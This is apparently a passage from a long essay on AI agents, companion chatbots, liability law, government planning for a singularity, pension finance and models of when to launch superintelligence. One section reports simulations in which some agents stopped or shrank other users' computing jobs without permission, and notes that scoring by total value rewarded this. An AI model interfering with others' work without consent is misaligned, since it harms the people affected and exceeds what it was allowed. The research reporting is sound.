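*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal agents. Everyone could have access to a decent basic agent, or credentials could ensure that agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching is hard when one side is a large company, because a customer cannot choose to bargain with a less capable bank. Access to a decent basic agent seems more useful, and it might still leave most consumers better off than they are now, facing companies' pricing software with no agent of their own.

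### One agent each, or one for everybody

Even equally capable agents can produce poor results when each serves a different person. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in 77 scenarios where users wanted more of a shared resource than was available. They compared how well the whole group did when a single coordinator served everyone with how well it did when each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another.

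| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | Urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

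The fourth setting was a group food order, restaurant booking or trip, in which one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Part of the trouble was that agents left the work to others. With the computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. But agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher, so judging agents by total value can reward behaviour that users would resent.

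In the group bookings, messages often arrived too late. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had it in view at checkout in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 trials with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

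Better instructions helped even more at the clinic. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients on the same day, use information that arrived through relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 95% of the time. The coordinator had succeeded 84% of the time, but without those instructions.

A single coordinator is therefore not the only solution, which matters because rivals will rarely agree on one. A tenant, for example, would be unwise to share an agent with the landlord. The coordinator also held everyone's requests, so users would give up privacy as well as an agent of their own. That may be reasonable for people who share a calendar or a dinner order. The experiments were simulations, and AI models judged whether agents had interfered without consent. Nobody had checked these models against human judges, but the main scores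 do not depend on their judgments because they came from records of what the agents did.

### Companions and loneliness

Estimates of how many people use AI for company depend heavily on the question asked. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) puts the figure at 72% for American teenagers, but the survey counted general tools such as ChatGPT as "digital friends". In the Gallup survey, 33% of young people had used AI as a companion. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had social interactions with AI. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, the share was 66% among people who use AI every day.

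Some people find AI easier to talk to than professionals. In Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), 51% of 3,800 people said it was easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, while 37% said so of psychologists. But an AI companion may be easy to talk to because it flatters people, which doesn't mean it helps them.

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not replaced human friends for most of them. Among those with an AI companion, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles.

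The survey cannot show that AI made anyone lonely, because it measured AI companion use and loneliness at the same time. Suppose that AI has no effect on loneliness and that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. If half of the lonely people and 26% of the others tried a companion, about a third of the whole group would use one, as in the survey. Among users, 45% would be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

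Something else might also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. A teenager who has just moved to a new town may feel lonely and have more free time to talk to a chatbot. Gallup found that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were particularly likely to have none of the kinds of friendship it asked about, and lacking such an adult could also affect how they use AI.

Following the same people over time is better because it shows whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that turning to chatbots did not make people less lonely, and its headline says it made them lonelier. The researchers also recorded major life events, which rules out some other explanations. But participants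 chose whether to use a chatbot, and those who did might have become lonelier anyway.

Experiments avoid that problem by assigning people at random. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion immediately reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Both results could be true if a companion comforts people for an evening but takes up time they might have spent making friends. A convincing test would give companions to some lonely people and not to others, and follow both groups for at least a year.

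### Duties and liability

A human agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, owes the client legal duties of care and loyalty, and may not take secret payments from the other side. Software is not a legal person and cannot owe duties, so the law has to place them on the people and companies that build, sell or use it.

Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, made the fullest early statement of what those duties should be in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They argued that a good assistant has to balance the interests of its user, its developer and society. An assistant fails to do this if it puts its developer before its user by promoting the developer's products, or puts its user before society by helping the user harass a neighbour. They also warned about manipulation, excessive emotional attachment, and assistants that leave everyone worse off by competing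 on their users' behalf, as the separate agents in *Worse Together* later did.

Before current agents existed, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued for a stricter rule, that companies which hold intimate information about their users should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from exploiting users. The objection is strongest for agents that earn money from advertising. It is weaker when users pay for the agent and can detect disloyalty, because the company then has more to lose from a bad reputation.

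At least for contracts, some law already applies to AI models that transact for people, so Anthropic overstated the gap when it wrote after Project Deal that legal frameworks for this "simply don't exist yet". Under a uniform law that nearly every American state has adopted since 1999, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person has reviewed it, so the owner of the duplicate snowboard would probably have had to pay for it. A business is also responsible for its own agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

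For other kinds of harm, Shahidi and colleagues describe a choice between negligence, under which someone pays only if they were careless, and strict liability, under which the company that made or deployed the agent pays whether or not it was careless. Strict liability gives companies more reason to prevent harm that users cannot foresee, but it may also discourage them from offering useful agents.

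A 2024 European Union directive imposes strict liability for defective software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help someone whose agent overpaid for a bicycle. California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It also requires providers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine, with a reminder at least every three hours.

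These rules mostly deal with harm that a victim can see. Project Deal suggests that people will often fail to notice when an agent serves them badly, and they can't sue over a loss they don't know about. Independent tests of agents before sale, and of their recommendations afterwards, would do more to keep agents loyal to their users than a right to sue would. Regulators could, for example, send the same shopping request to several agents and publish how often each one chose a worse deal that paid its maker a commission.

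When agents share a task, it can be unclear who should be liable for a mistake. If a group's agents order dinner too late for someone who must eat with medication, each user may have given reasonable instructions and each agent may have passed on its messages. The booking platform could have prevented the mistake by blocking checkout until the ordering agent had read those messages. Since the platform can add this check once for all users, it makes sense to hold it responsible.

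## How governments should plan when experts disagree about the singularity

Planning for a singularity is harder than writing rules for agents, which people can already buy, because some specialists expect a singularity within a few years and others call it science fiction. A finance ministry that believes the first group might leave its pension debts to a later generation that it expects to be much richer, while one that ignores them might be unprepared for mass unemployment.

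### Should such forecasts guide policy at all?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *If and Then* (2007) that much ethical debate about future technology wrongly moves from "if" a technology became possible to "then" we must deal with its consequences now. This reasoning treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way.

One of Nordmann's examples is life extension. He accepts that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But he thinks some advocates shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

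Nordmann quotes a newspaper article that predicted routine brain implants and a life expectancy of 110 within 30 years. The article included no assessment from brain scientists or medical researchers, and called its forecast "the most conservative of a range of scenarios". A forecast doesn't become more likely because someone else has made a wilder one. Nordmann is equally suspicious of charts that extend Moore's law from computer chips to all technology.

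His practical complaint is that ethical concern is limited, so people who debate immortality have less time for problems such as whether nanoparticles already in use are toxic. He would rather have ethicists examine what scientists promise their funders and who gets the research money.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave scientists without guidance. In her view, what makes a problem worth attention is how much good the attention can do, and an unlikely event can qualify if it would be bad enough. In terms of costs and benefits, preparation is worthwhile if

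p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and c is the cost of preparing. If an event has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, and preparation would prevent a tenth of it, then it is worth spending up to $10 billion. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss, and draws on environmental ethics for support.

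Roache is right that a low probability is not enough reason to ignore something. But nobody has measured p for a singularity, and r is usually a guess too. With a large enough L, the formula can justify almost any policy. Nordmann's point about scarcity also still holds despite her reply, because spending the $10 billion is justified only if it does more good than it would elsewhere.

His list of premature topics has held up only in part. He included preparing for global abundance from molecular manufacturing, which still does not exist. He also included changing criminal law to deal with machines that act by themselves. By 2026 legislators were writing liability rules for AI agents, though they placed the liability on companies.

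Nordmann made an exception for climate change. When people hear that the Netherlands will flood if current warming continues, they ask whether the warming will continue and how to stop it, which are questions about present evidence. Governments could treat the singularity the same way, starting with what they can already measure, such as economic growth and employment.

### Measures that pay off either way

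Edward Rubin (2020), a law professor, also uses climate change as his model in *Beneficial Precaution*. He defines the singularity as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. If it comes and society is unprepared, he expects inequality and unemployment severe enough to destroy democracy.

Specialists disagreed about climate change for about three decades. During that time, Rubin argues, governments could have built renewable energy and mass transit, which would have been useful even if the sceptics had been right. He wants governments to prepare for the singularity with measures that would soften the crisis if it comes and bring immediate benefits, or at worst do minor harm.

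This is more definite than the usual precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has complained that the principle is "hopelessly vague" about how much precaution to take, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

If a measure costs 100 and returns 110 even without a singularity, a government should adopt it whatever forecasters predict. If another measure that costs 100 returns only 90 without a singularity but 300 with one, it is worthwhile when the probability of a singularity is above (100 − 90)/(300 − 90), or about 5%. People who put the probability at 10% and people who put it at 90% can therefore agree on the second measure, though measures with returns like these are difficult to find.

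Rubin's first proposal is to retrain unemployed people for service jobs. In the United States, a large randomised study of federal programmes found that offering people money for training did not raise their earnings within 30 months. But some programmes that train people for a particular industry have raised earnings by more than a tenth, so well-designed retraining can pay for itself in an ordinary economy. After the singularity Rubin fears, however, machines could learn the new jobs too, perhaps before the trainees had finished. Retraining would then help only with work that customers want a human to do.

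More arts funding easily meets the test of doing only minor harm. The National Endowment for the Arts, the main federal arts funder in the US, had a budget of $207 million in 2024, about 60 cents per American, so doubling it would cost little. The extra funding would give people something to do, though not an income. As AI gets better at making pictures and music, the best use of the money may be to help people take part in the arts themselves. People kept playing chess after Deep Blue beat the world champion, and they would probably keep singing in choirs.

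Rubin also wants schools to prepare pupils for leisure as well as work. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work about 15 hours a week within a century. Schools that had acted on this would have left pupils undertrained for working weeks of about 40 hours. However, people already spend many years in retirement, so teaching music, sport and reading for pleasure has some value even without a singularity. This supports protecting these subjects, but only weakly supports replacing vocational subjects with them.

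None of the three measures would provide an income, which people without work would need first. Better unemployment insurance would fit Rubin's principle more closely, because it is useful in every recession.

### Policy aims for superintelligence, or for a normal technology

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and ask how that should change a government's priorities. They try not to favour any political ideology. For example, they ask whether superintelligence would be a reason for someone to care more about equality, however much that person cares about it now. They compare the result to a vector field, a map of arrows that shows which way to move from each starting point.

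The aims fall under four headings:

- **Efficiency:** AI should be safe and its benefits should arrive soon, without chaos. If countries fail to cooperate in the face of a catastrophe, someone should be able to prevent it.
- **Allocation:** everyone should get a share of the gains, because everyone bears the risk. Their example is a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Wealth and power should not suddenly become concentrated.
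- **Population:** nobody should mistreat digital minds that can suffer, and there should be limits on creating new ones. Otherwise a digital citizen with a vote could win an election by making copies of itself.
- **Process:** decision-makers should understand the technology, act quickly and be ready to revise old principles. An AI that could persuade anyone of anything would make consent a poor safeguard, for instance, so people might need an AI adviser before signing a contract.

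Bostrom and his co-authors think the case for giving every person $40,000 a year would be much stronger than the case for a basic income today if it took 5% of world output. The world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the economy might double every year, or even every month, after human-level machine intelligence, in which case six doublings would take six years or less. A promise to share wealth on this scale would cost today's taxpayers almost nothing, because it would apply only if the growth happened.

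There is also an argument for promising early to share the benefits of superintelligent AI. While nobody knows who will control it, most people and countries would gain from such an agreement, just as homeowners gain from fire insurance before they know whose house will burn. The argument gets weaker as leaders emerge, because a company or country that expects to win has less reason to sign.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy slowly, over decades, as electricity did. They also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They want governments to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They oppose limiting powerful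 AI to a few trusted companies, since that would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' security.

Someone could accept much of both lists, since safety research and adaptable institutions are useful whether or not superintelligence is near. The sharpest conflict is over emergency powers. Bostrom and his co-authors want the world to be able to set up intensive global surveillance, or a single world authority, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. Such powers would be a grave danger with no benefit if AI is a normal technology, but resilience might not be enough if superintelligence lets people build a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity. Rubin's principle supports incident reporting, which is useful either way, but not preparing for a world authority.

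The events of 2026 support only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI advanced much faster in mathematics than a comparison with electricity would suggest. But its effect on the whole economy was still hard to see, as they expected.

### Kling's race between growth and Medicare

The economist Arnold Kling tried to work out what Kurzweil's forecasts would mean for public finances. In a post for Econlib (2003), he described a contest between Moore's law, which makes the economy richer, and Medicare, whose costs rise as the population ages. A later post for Econlib (2010) sets out the four possible outcomes:

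| | Moore's law fails | Moore's law succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicare reformed** | Low Gear | Capitalist Utopia |
| **Medicare not reformed** | Economic Implosion | Affordable Welfare State |

In the implosion scenario, taxes on workers rise so far that many of the most productive people move abroad or work illegally. The government then raises taxes on those who remain, which drives out more of them. In the affordable welfare state scenario, growth covers the cost of benefits without any cuts. Kling concluded in another post for Econlib (2003) that it was safest to reform benefits in case the optimists were wrong. Reform would act as insurance, but if the growth does arrive, some people will have lived on smaller pensions unnecessarily, and it will be too late to compensate those who have died.

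Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, took Kurzweil's view that the pace of innovation doubled every decade to mean that growth in productivity, the output of each worker, would double too. Productivity had grown about 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, so it would grow 7% a year in the next decade and 14% a year in the one after. Output per worker would then be 1.07¹⁰ × 1.14¹⁰, or about 7.3, times as high by 2025, and average income would rise from $35,000 to more than $250,000. Kling said economic growth would outpace public debt if output per person grew more than fivefold, which requires growth of about 8.4% a year for 20 years. The debt would then look like "a molehill by 2040".

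It lost by a wide margin. FAI compares output of about $44,000 per person in 2005 with about $70,000 twenty years later, a rise of 59%. Even that is probably too high, because the two figures seem to use prices from different years. Official figures at constant prices show a rise of about 30%. Kling had already written in 2010 that the singularity was "definitely behind schedule". He also doubted that politicians would manage the benefits problem competently, and feared that public employees and pensioners would take what they could while the money lasted.

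### Hibbard's productivity explosion

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2004), in *Social Security and the coming Productivity Explosion*, made the opposite argument about pensions. Social Security's trustees expected its fund to run out in 2042. They assumed productivity would grow by 1.6% a year, although it had grown by 2.5% a year over the previous ten years. Hibbard said slightly faster growth would turn the shortfall into a surplus. He also expected machines that could do every human job to arrive well within the trustees' 75-year forecast.

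Hibbard thought that once machines had ended scarcity, society would have to work out how to share goods when nobody had a job. He expected incentives to matter much less then, so he opposed a plan to replace part of Social Security with individual investment accounts, which reward people for investing well.

The claim about slightly faster growth is too optimistic, because pensions partly keep up with wages. Under the American system, someone's first pension payment reflects wages at the time, and later payments rise only with prices. Growth helps because the pensions of people who retired long ago fall behind current wages. A commenter on Kling's 2003 post estimated that doubling real wage growth from 1.1% to 2.2% a year would cut the 75-year shortfall from 1.9% of wages to 0.8%.

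A simple model shows how much it helps. In the model, everyone works for 45 years and retires on 40% of the average wage, and pensions then rise only with inflation. The table gives the share of wages that workers must pay to fund 20-year retirements, and the share for the 85-year retirements that would result if people lived to 150 and still retired at 65.

| Yearly growth in real wages | Cost with 20 years of retirement | Cost with 85 years of retirement |
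|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 16% | 49% |
| 2.2% | 14% | 34% |
| 8.4% (Kling's fivefold growth) | 9% | 11% |

Growth on Kling's scale could pay even for very long retirements, but without that growth, longer lives would be ruinously expensive at the present retirement age. A government therefore has to consider whether the growth or the longer lives might come first. The savings also depend on voters accepting very unequal pensions. With growth of 8.4%, someone who had been retired for 20 years would receive a fifth as much as a new retiree.

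Full automation would also threaten Social Security's funding, most of which comes from a tax on wages. If wages fell from 60% to 20% of national income, the economy would have to triple for the tax to raise as much as before. If nobody had a job, the tax would raise nothing, however rich the country was. The government would have to tax profits or property instead, or own some of the machines. Hibbard's *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* lists sharing wealth under "100% unemployment" as a political task, along with democratic control of the technology. He favours regulated development over a ban or complete freedom.

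So far the trustees' assumption has been closer to the truth than Hibbard's. American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. By 2025 the trustees expected Social Security's combined funds to run out in 2034, eight years earlier than in the forecast Hibbard had considered too pessimistic. His prediction about machines could still come true in the next half century, but the government cannot wait that long to fix a pension system that runs short in 2034.

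### The growth record up to late 2026

Kurzweil's growth forecast did no better than Kling's. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that the economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year. FAI found that from 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil left the forecast out of later reprints of the essay.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil argues that official figures miss most of the value of information technology because so much of it is free. For example, about 186 million American adults used social media in 2020, and he assumes each spent 35 minutes a day on Facebook. If their time was worth at least the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, Facebook gave them about $287 billion of value in a year, far more than it earned from advertising.

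Kurzweil is right that free products have value, but this estimate overstates progress. Without Facebook, people would have spent most of those hours on something else they enjoyed, such as television. FAI adds that even if the estimate is right, this value cannot pay for pensions, because a government cannot tax enjoyment that nobody pays for.

FAI wrote in January 2026 that growth had exceeded 3.5% in most quarters since Donald Trump returned to office. Later figures make the record look more ordinary. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 2.1% for the first quarter of 2026. The bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026)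 gives 2.2% for the second quarter and 4.3% for the third. These are annual rates, which show how much the economy would grow if it kept the same pace for a year. Over the four quarters to September 2026, the economy grew by about 2.2%.

Fast growth in the third quarter is also weak evidence that AI has made workers more productive. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), which reports the first estimate, attributes the growth to AI investment and consumer spending. Building a data centre adds to national output even if its computers never do anything useful. Such investment shows that companies expect an AI boom.

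FAI used a standard statistical model to work out what growth rate would count as a real break with the past. The model predicts growth g in each quarter from the two quarters before:

g(t) = a + b₁g(t − 1) + b₂g(t − 2) + error

FAI fitted a model to growth data from the end of 2020 onwards and calculated a range that should contain 99% of quarterly results through 2027 if nothing fundamental changed. Growth of 5% was inside that range, so the prediction by an OpenAI employee known as Roon, that growth would exceed 5% in 2027, could come true without any change in the underlying trend. Musk had predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and perhaps triple-digit growth in about five years. Growth of 10% was well outside the range, so even one quarter at that rate would be strong evidence for his view, unless the economy was just recovering from a crisis.

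The test is good at ruling out false alarms but would be slow to detect a moderate acceleration. Its range is wide because it uses only about 20 quarters of data, including the rebound from the pandemic. If AI raised growth from 2% to 4%, the results would stay within that range.

For public debt, a moderate acceleration would matter a great deal. If debt is a share d of national income, interest after inflation is r, growth is g, and the government's yearly deficit before interest is a share p of income, then next year's debt is:

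d(1 + r)/(1 + g) + p

Suppose a government has debt of 100% of national income, pays 2% interest and runs a deficit before interest of 2.5% of national income, which are round numbers close to the American ones. With growth of 2.2%, debt rises to 102.3% after a year. With growth of 4.6%, it stays at 100%, and with 10% it falls to about 95%. An AI boom far short of a singularity could therefore stabilise the debt without cuts to benefits. But the boom would have to last for decades, and faster growth usually raises interest rates because companies want to borrow more. If interest rose to 3%, growth would have to reach 5.6% to keep the debt stable.

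### If AI improves leisure more than work

In the table, Kling assumes that if the technology succeeds, the economy will produce more for the government to tax. FAI adds the possibility of a leisure shock, in which better entertainment draws people away from work. They might be happier, but they would earn less and pay less tax.

If AI brings superb entertainment but only ordinary growth, a government that has cut benefits in advance gets what FAI calls a "consumer utopia". A government that has not cut them could face a fiscal crisis even though the technology has succeeded. If AI mainly raises productivity, the government can afford the welfare state, as Kling describes, if benefits stay in place. If they are cut, the result is a "producer utopia" in which most people earn enough to pay for their own retirement.

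This correction to the table is important, but the measured effect is small. The study of video games and young men's work attributed a fall of about 2% in their working hours to better computer leisure. If everyone's hours fell by 2%, the economy would lose about one year's growth. A fall of 11%, the rough estimate for a world where virtual entertainment fills 40% of leisure, would erase about five years' growth and seriously weaken public finances.

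FAI suggests that a government could recover some of the money if companies charged each customer close to the most that person would pay, because more of the value of digital entertainment would then appear as taxable revenue. Customers would lose much of what they now enjoy for free, so voters seem unlikely to support this as a way to fund pensions. FAI forecasts that the typical American's living standards will rise modestly through 2035 and considers it premature to risk a fiscal crisis in the hope of something better.

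### What public bodies have said

Governments have discussed the singularity for almost two decades. *Nanotechnology* (2007), a study by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, has a section called "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". It follows a federal nanotechnology adviser's timetable, under which devices that move through the body and repair DNA might appear between 2015 and 2020. The study adds the singularity as a final stage, which it attributes to "some observers" without endorsing it. It also repeats the mathematical mistake that every exponential curve eventually reaches an almost infinite growth rate.

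The committee was right to expect daily life to change more slowly than science, as happened with office computers. It thought markets would guide the technology better than any collective political process, but it still wanted government to watch for specific dangers and make companies disclose their safety tests. This position is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Hibbard's support for democratic control.

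In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House described an intelligence explosion and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the best near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified, because work on today's safety and security problems would also prepare people for worse ones. Rubin made a similar argument in 2020. The White House's version is weaker for problems that don't yet exist on a smaller scale, such as a wage tax that stops raising money.

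Official economic forecasts in 2026 still did not include a singularity. In February the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the budget, projected that economic growth would average a little under 2% a year over the next decade and federal debt would rise from about 100% to 120% of national income. The White House's economic advisers were more open to a large change. In January they published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and considered whether AI would widen the gap between countries.

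The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries and backed by more than 30 governments and international bodies, described an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless or harmful rules if they act before there is good evidence, but they may act too late if they wait for proof.

Laws that take effect only under set conditions can avoid part of this dilemma. Under an American law from 1970, extra weeks of unemployment benefit begin automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes a certain level. Finland's pension age will rise with life expectancy from 2030. A similar law could move taxes from wages to profits if wages fell below a set share of national income. Legislators who disagree completely about the singularity could vote for it, because it would not change taxes unless wages fell below that share.

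The conditions would have to depend on more than one quarter's data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5% in August, and had raised the figure to 2.2% by November. Governments could wait a year for reliable figures when planning pensions, which change slowly, but they would have to prevent a catastrophe of the kind that worries Bostrom and his co-authors before it appeared in any statistics.

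## Whether the promise of longer life is a reason to hurry

Some people think governments and companies should not just prepare for superintelligence but build it as soon as they can, because it could save people who would otherwise die of old age. Their argument has five premises:

1. Without new medicine, nearly everyone now alive will die of ageing or disease.
2. A superintelligence that shared human goals could supply treatments that prevent most of these deaths.
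3. Each year of delay in building it delays the treatments by a year, and people who die in that year lose the long lives they could have had.
4. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but a large enough gain in life is worth some risk of that.
5. The actual risk is low enough, and waiting would not lower it by enough to make up for the deaths.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Nobody has yet proved that any treatment slows human ageing, but the argument for hurrying depends only on a reasonable chance that AI would find one.

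### The break-even risk

Suppose someone has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence arrived today, it would kill them immediately with probability p and otherwise leave them with 110 years. Accepting the risk gives them (1 − p) × 110 years on average, and refusing it gives them 40. The two are equal when p = 1 − 40/110, or about 64%, so someone who values every year equally should accept any risk below that.

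Few people would accept a risk near 64%, and there are good reasons to put the figure lower. Someone who values each year 3% less than the one before would value the 110 years only 37% more than the 40. People also tend to value the hundredth extra year less than the tenth. Bostrom draws on health economics to suggest that the value of a life rises with roughly the 0.74 power of its length, so 110 years are worth about 2.1 times as much as 40. Even a friendly superintelligence might not find a treatment for ageing.

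| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally and the treatment is certain | 64% |
| Value rises with the 0.74 power of length | 53% |
| The treatment has a one-in-four chance of existing | 30% |
| Each year is worth 3% less than the one before | 27% |
| All three changes together | 6% |

A 6% chance of death is still far more than most people would accept from a routine operation. But the example compares only getting superintelligence now with never getting it, and it leaves out everyone else.

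### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept. He first considered only the gain in wealth, from an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never start. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up".

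His second model adds longer life and replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment society adopts the AI. Total welfare is:

U(g, m) = N₀ū/(ρ − b + m) + [N₀c₀^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)] × 1/[ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g]

Here N₀ is the population at the start, c₀ is consumption per person, g is its growth rate, m is the death rate, b is the birth rate and ρ is the rate at which society discounts future welfare. The formula applies when γ is above 1. In that case there is a limit, ū, to how good a year of life can be, however rich people become. The second term is negative and represents what people lose by falling short of that limit. Society should adopt the AI if the risk of extinction is below:

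δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000. With γ at 2 and consumption set to 1, ū is 7. He sets ρ − b at 1% and assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Welfare per person is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare rises to 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years, welfare rises to 458, and the highest acceptable risk is 29%.

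| γ | 10% growth, life expectancy 100 | 10% growth, life expectancy 200 | Infinite consumption, life expectancy 100 | Infinite consumption, life expectancy 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Economists mostly use values of γ above 1, and if γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer life justifies much more risk because it does not lose value the way extra consumption does. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a 26% risk even if the economy grew no faster.

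The model assumes that the treatments work and arrive immediately. If AI has only a one-in-four chance of halving the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 29% to 12%. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety research can still lower the risk, and that his calculation applies once research no longer can. He did not intend his figures to settle whether to stop AI.

### Bostrom on when to launch

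Bostrom considers how long to wait before launching superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive now. He compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch their risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

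In his next model, safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time. Let p₀ be the risk of a launch today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, people should launch immediately. Otherwise they should wait until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), the level at which another year of waiting would lose as many years of life as it saved. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is about 19%.

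| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The figure of 31 years corrects a misprint that a reader found in the paper. Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes some waits much longer. For example, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting moves the best time to launch from now to 29 years from now. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best time is again now.

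The model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1/40 means that about 200 million people die each year, more than three times the real number. People have about 40 years left on average, but relatively few of them will die in the next decade. With the real death rate of about 0.75%, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. If the risk today is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay would be somewhat shorter in practice because today's population would get older during the wait.

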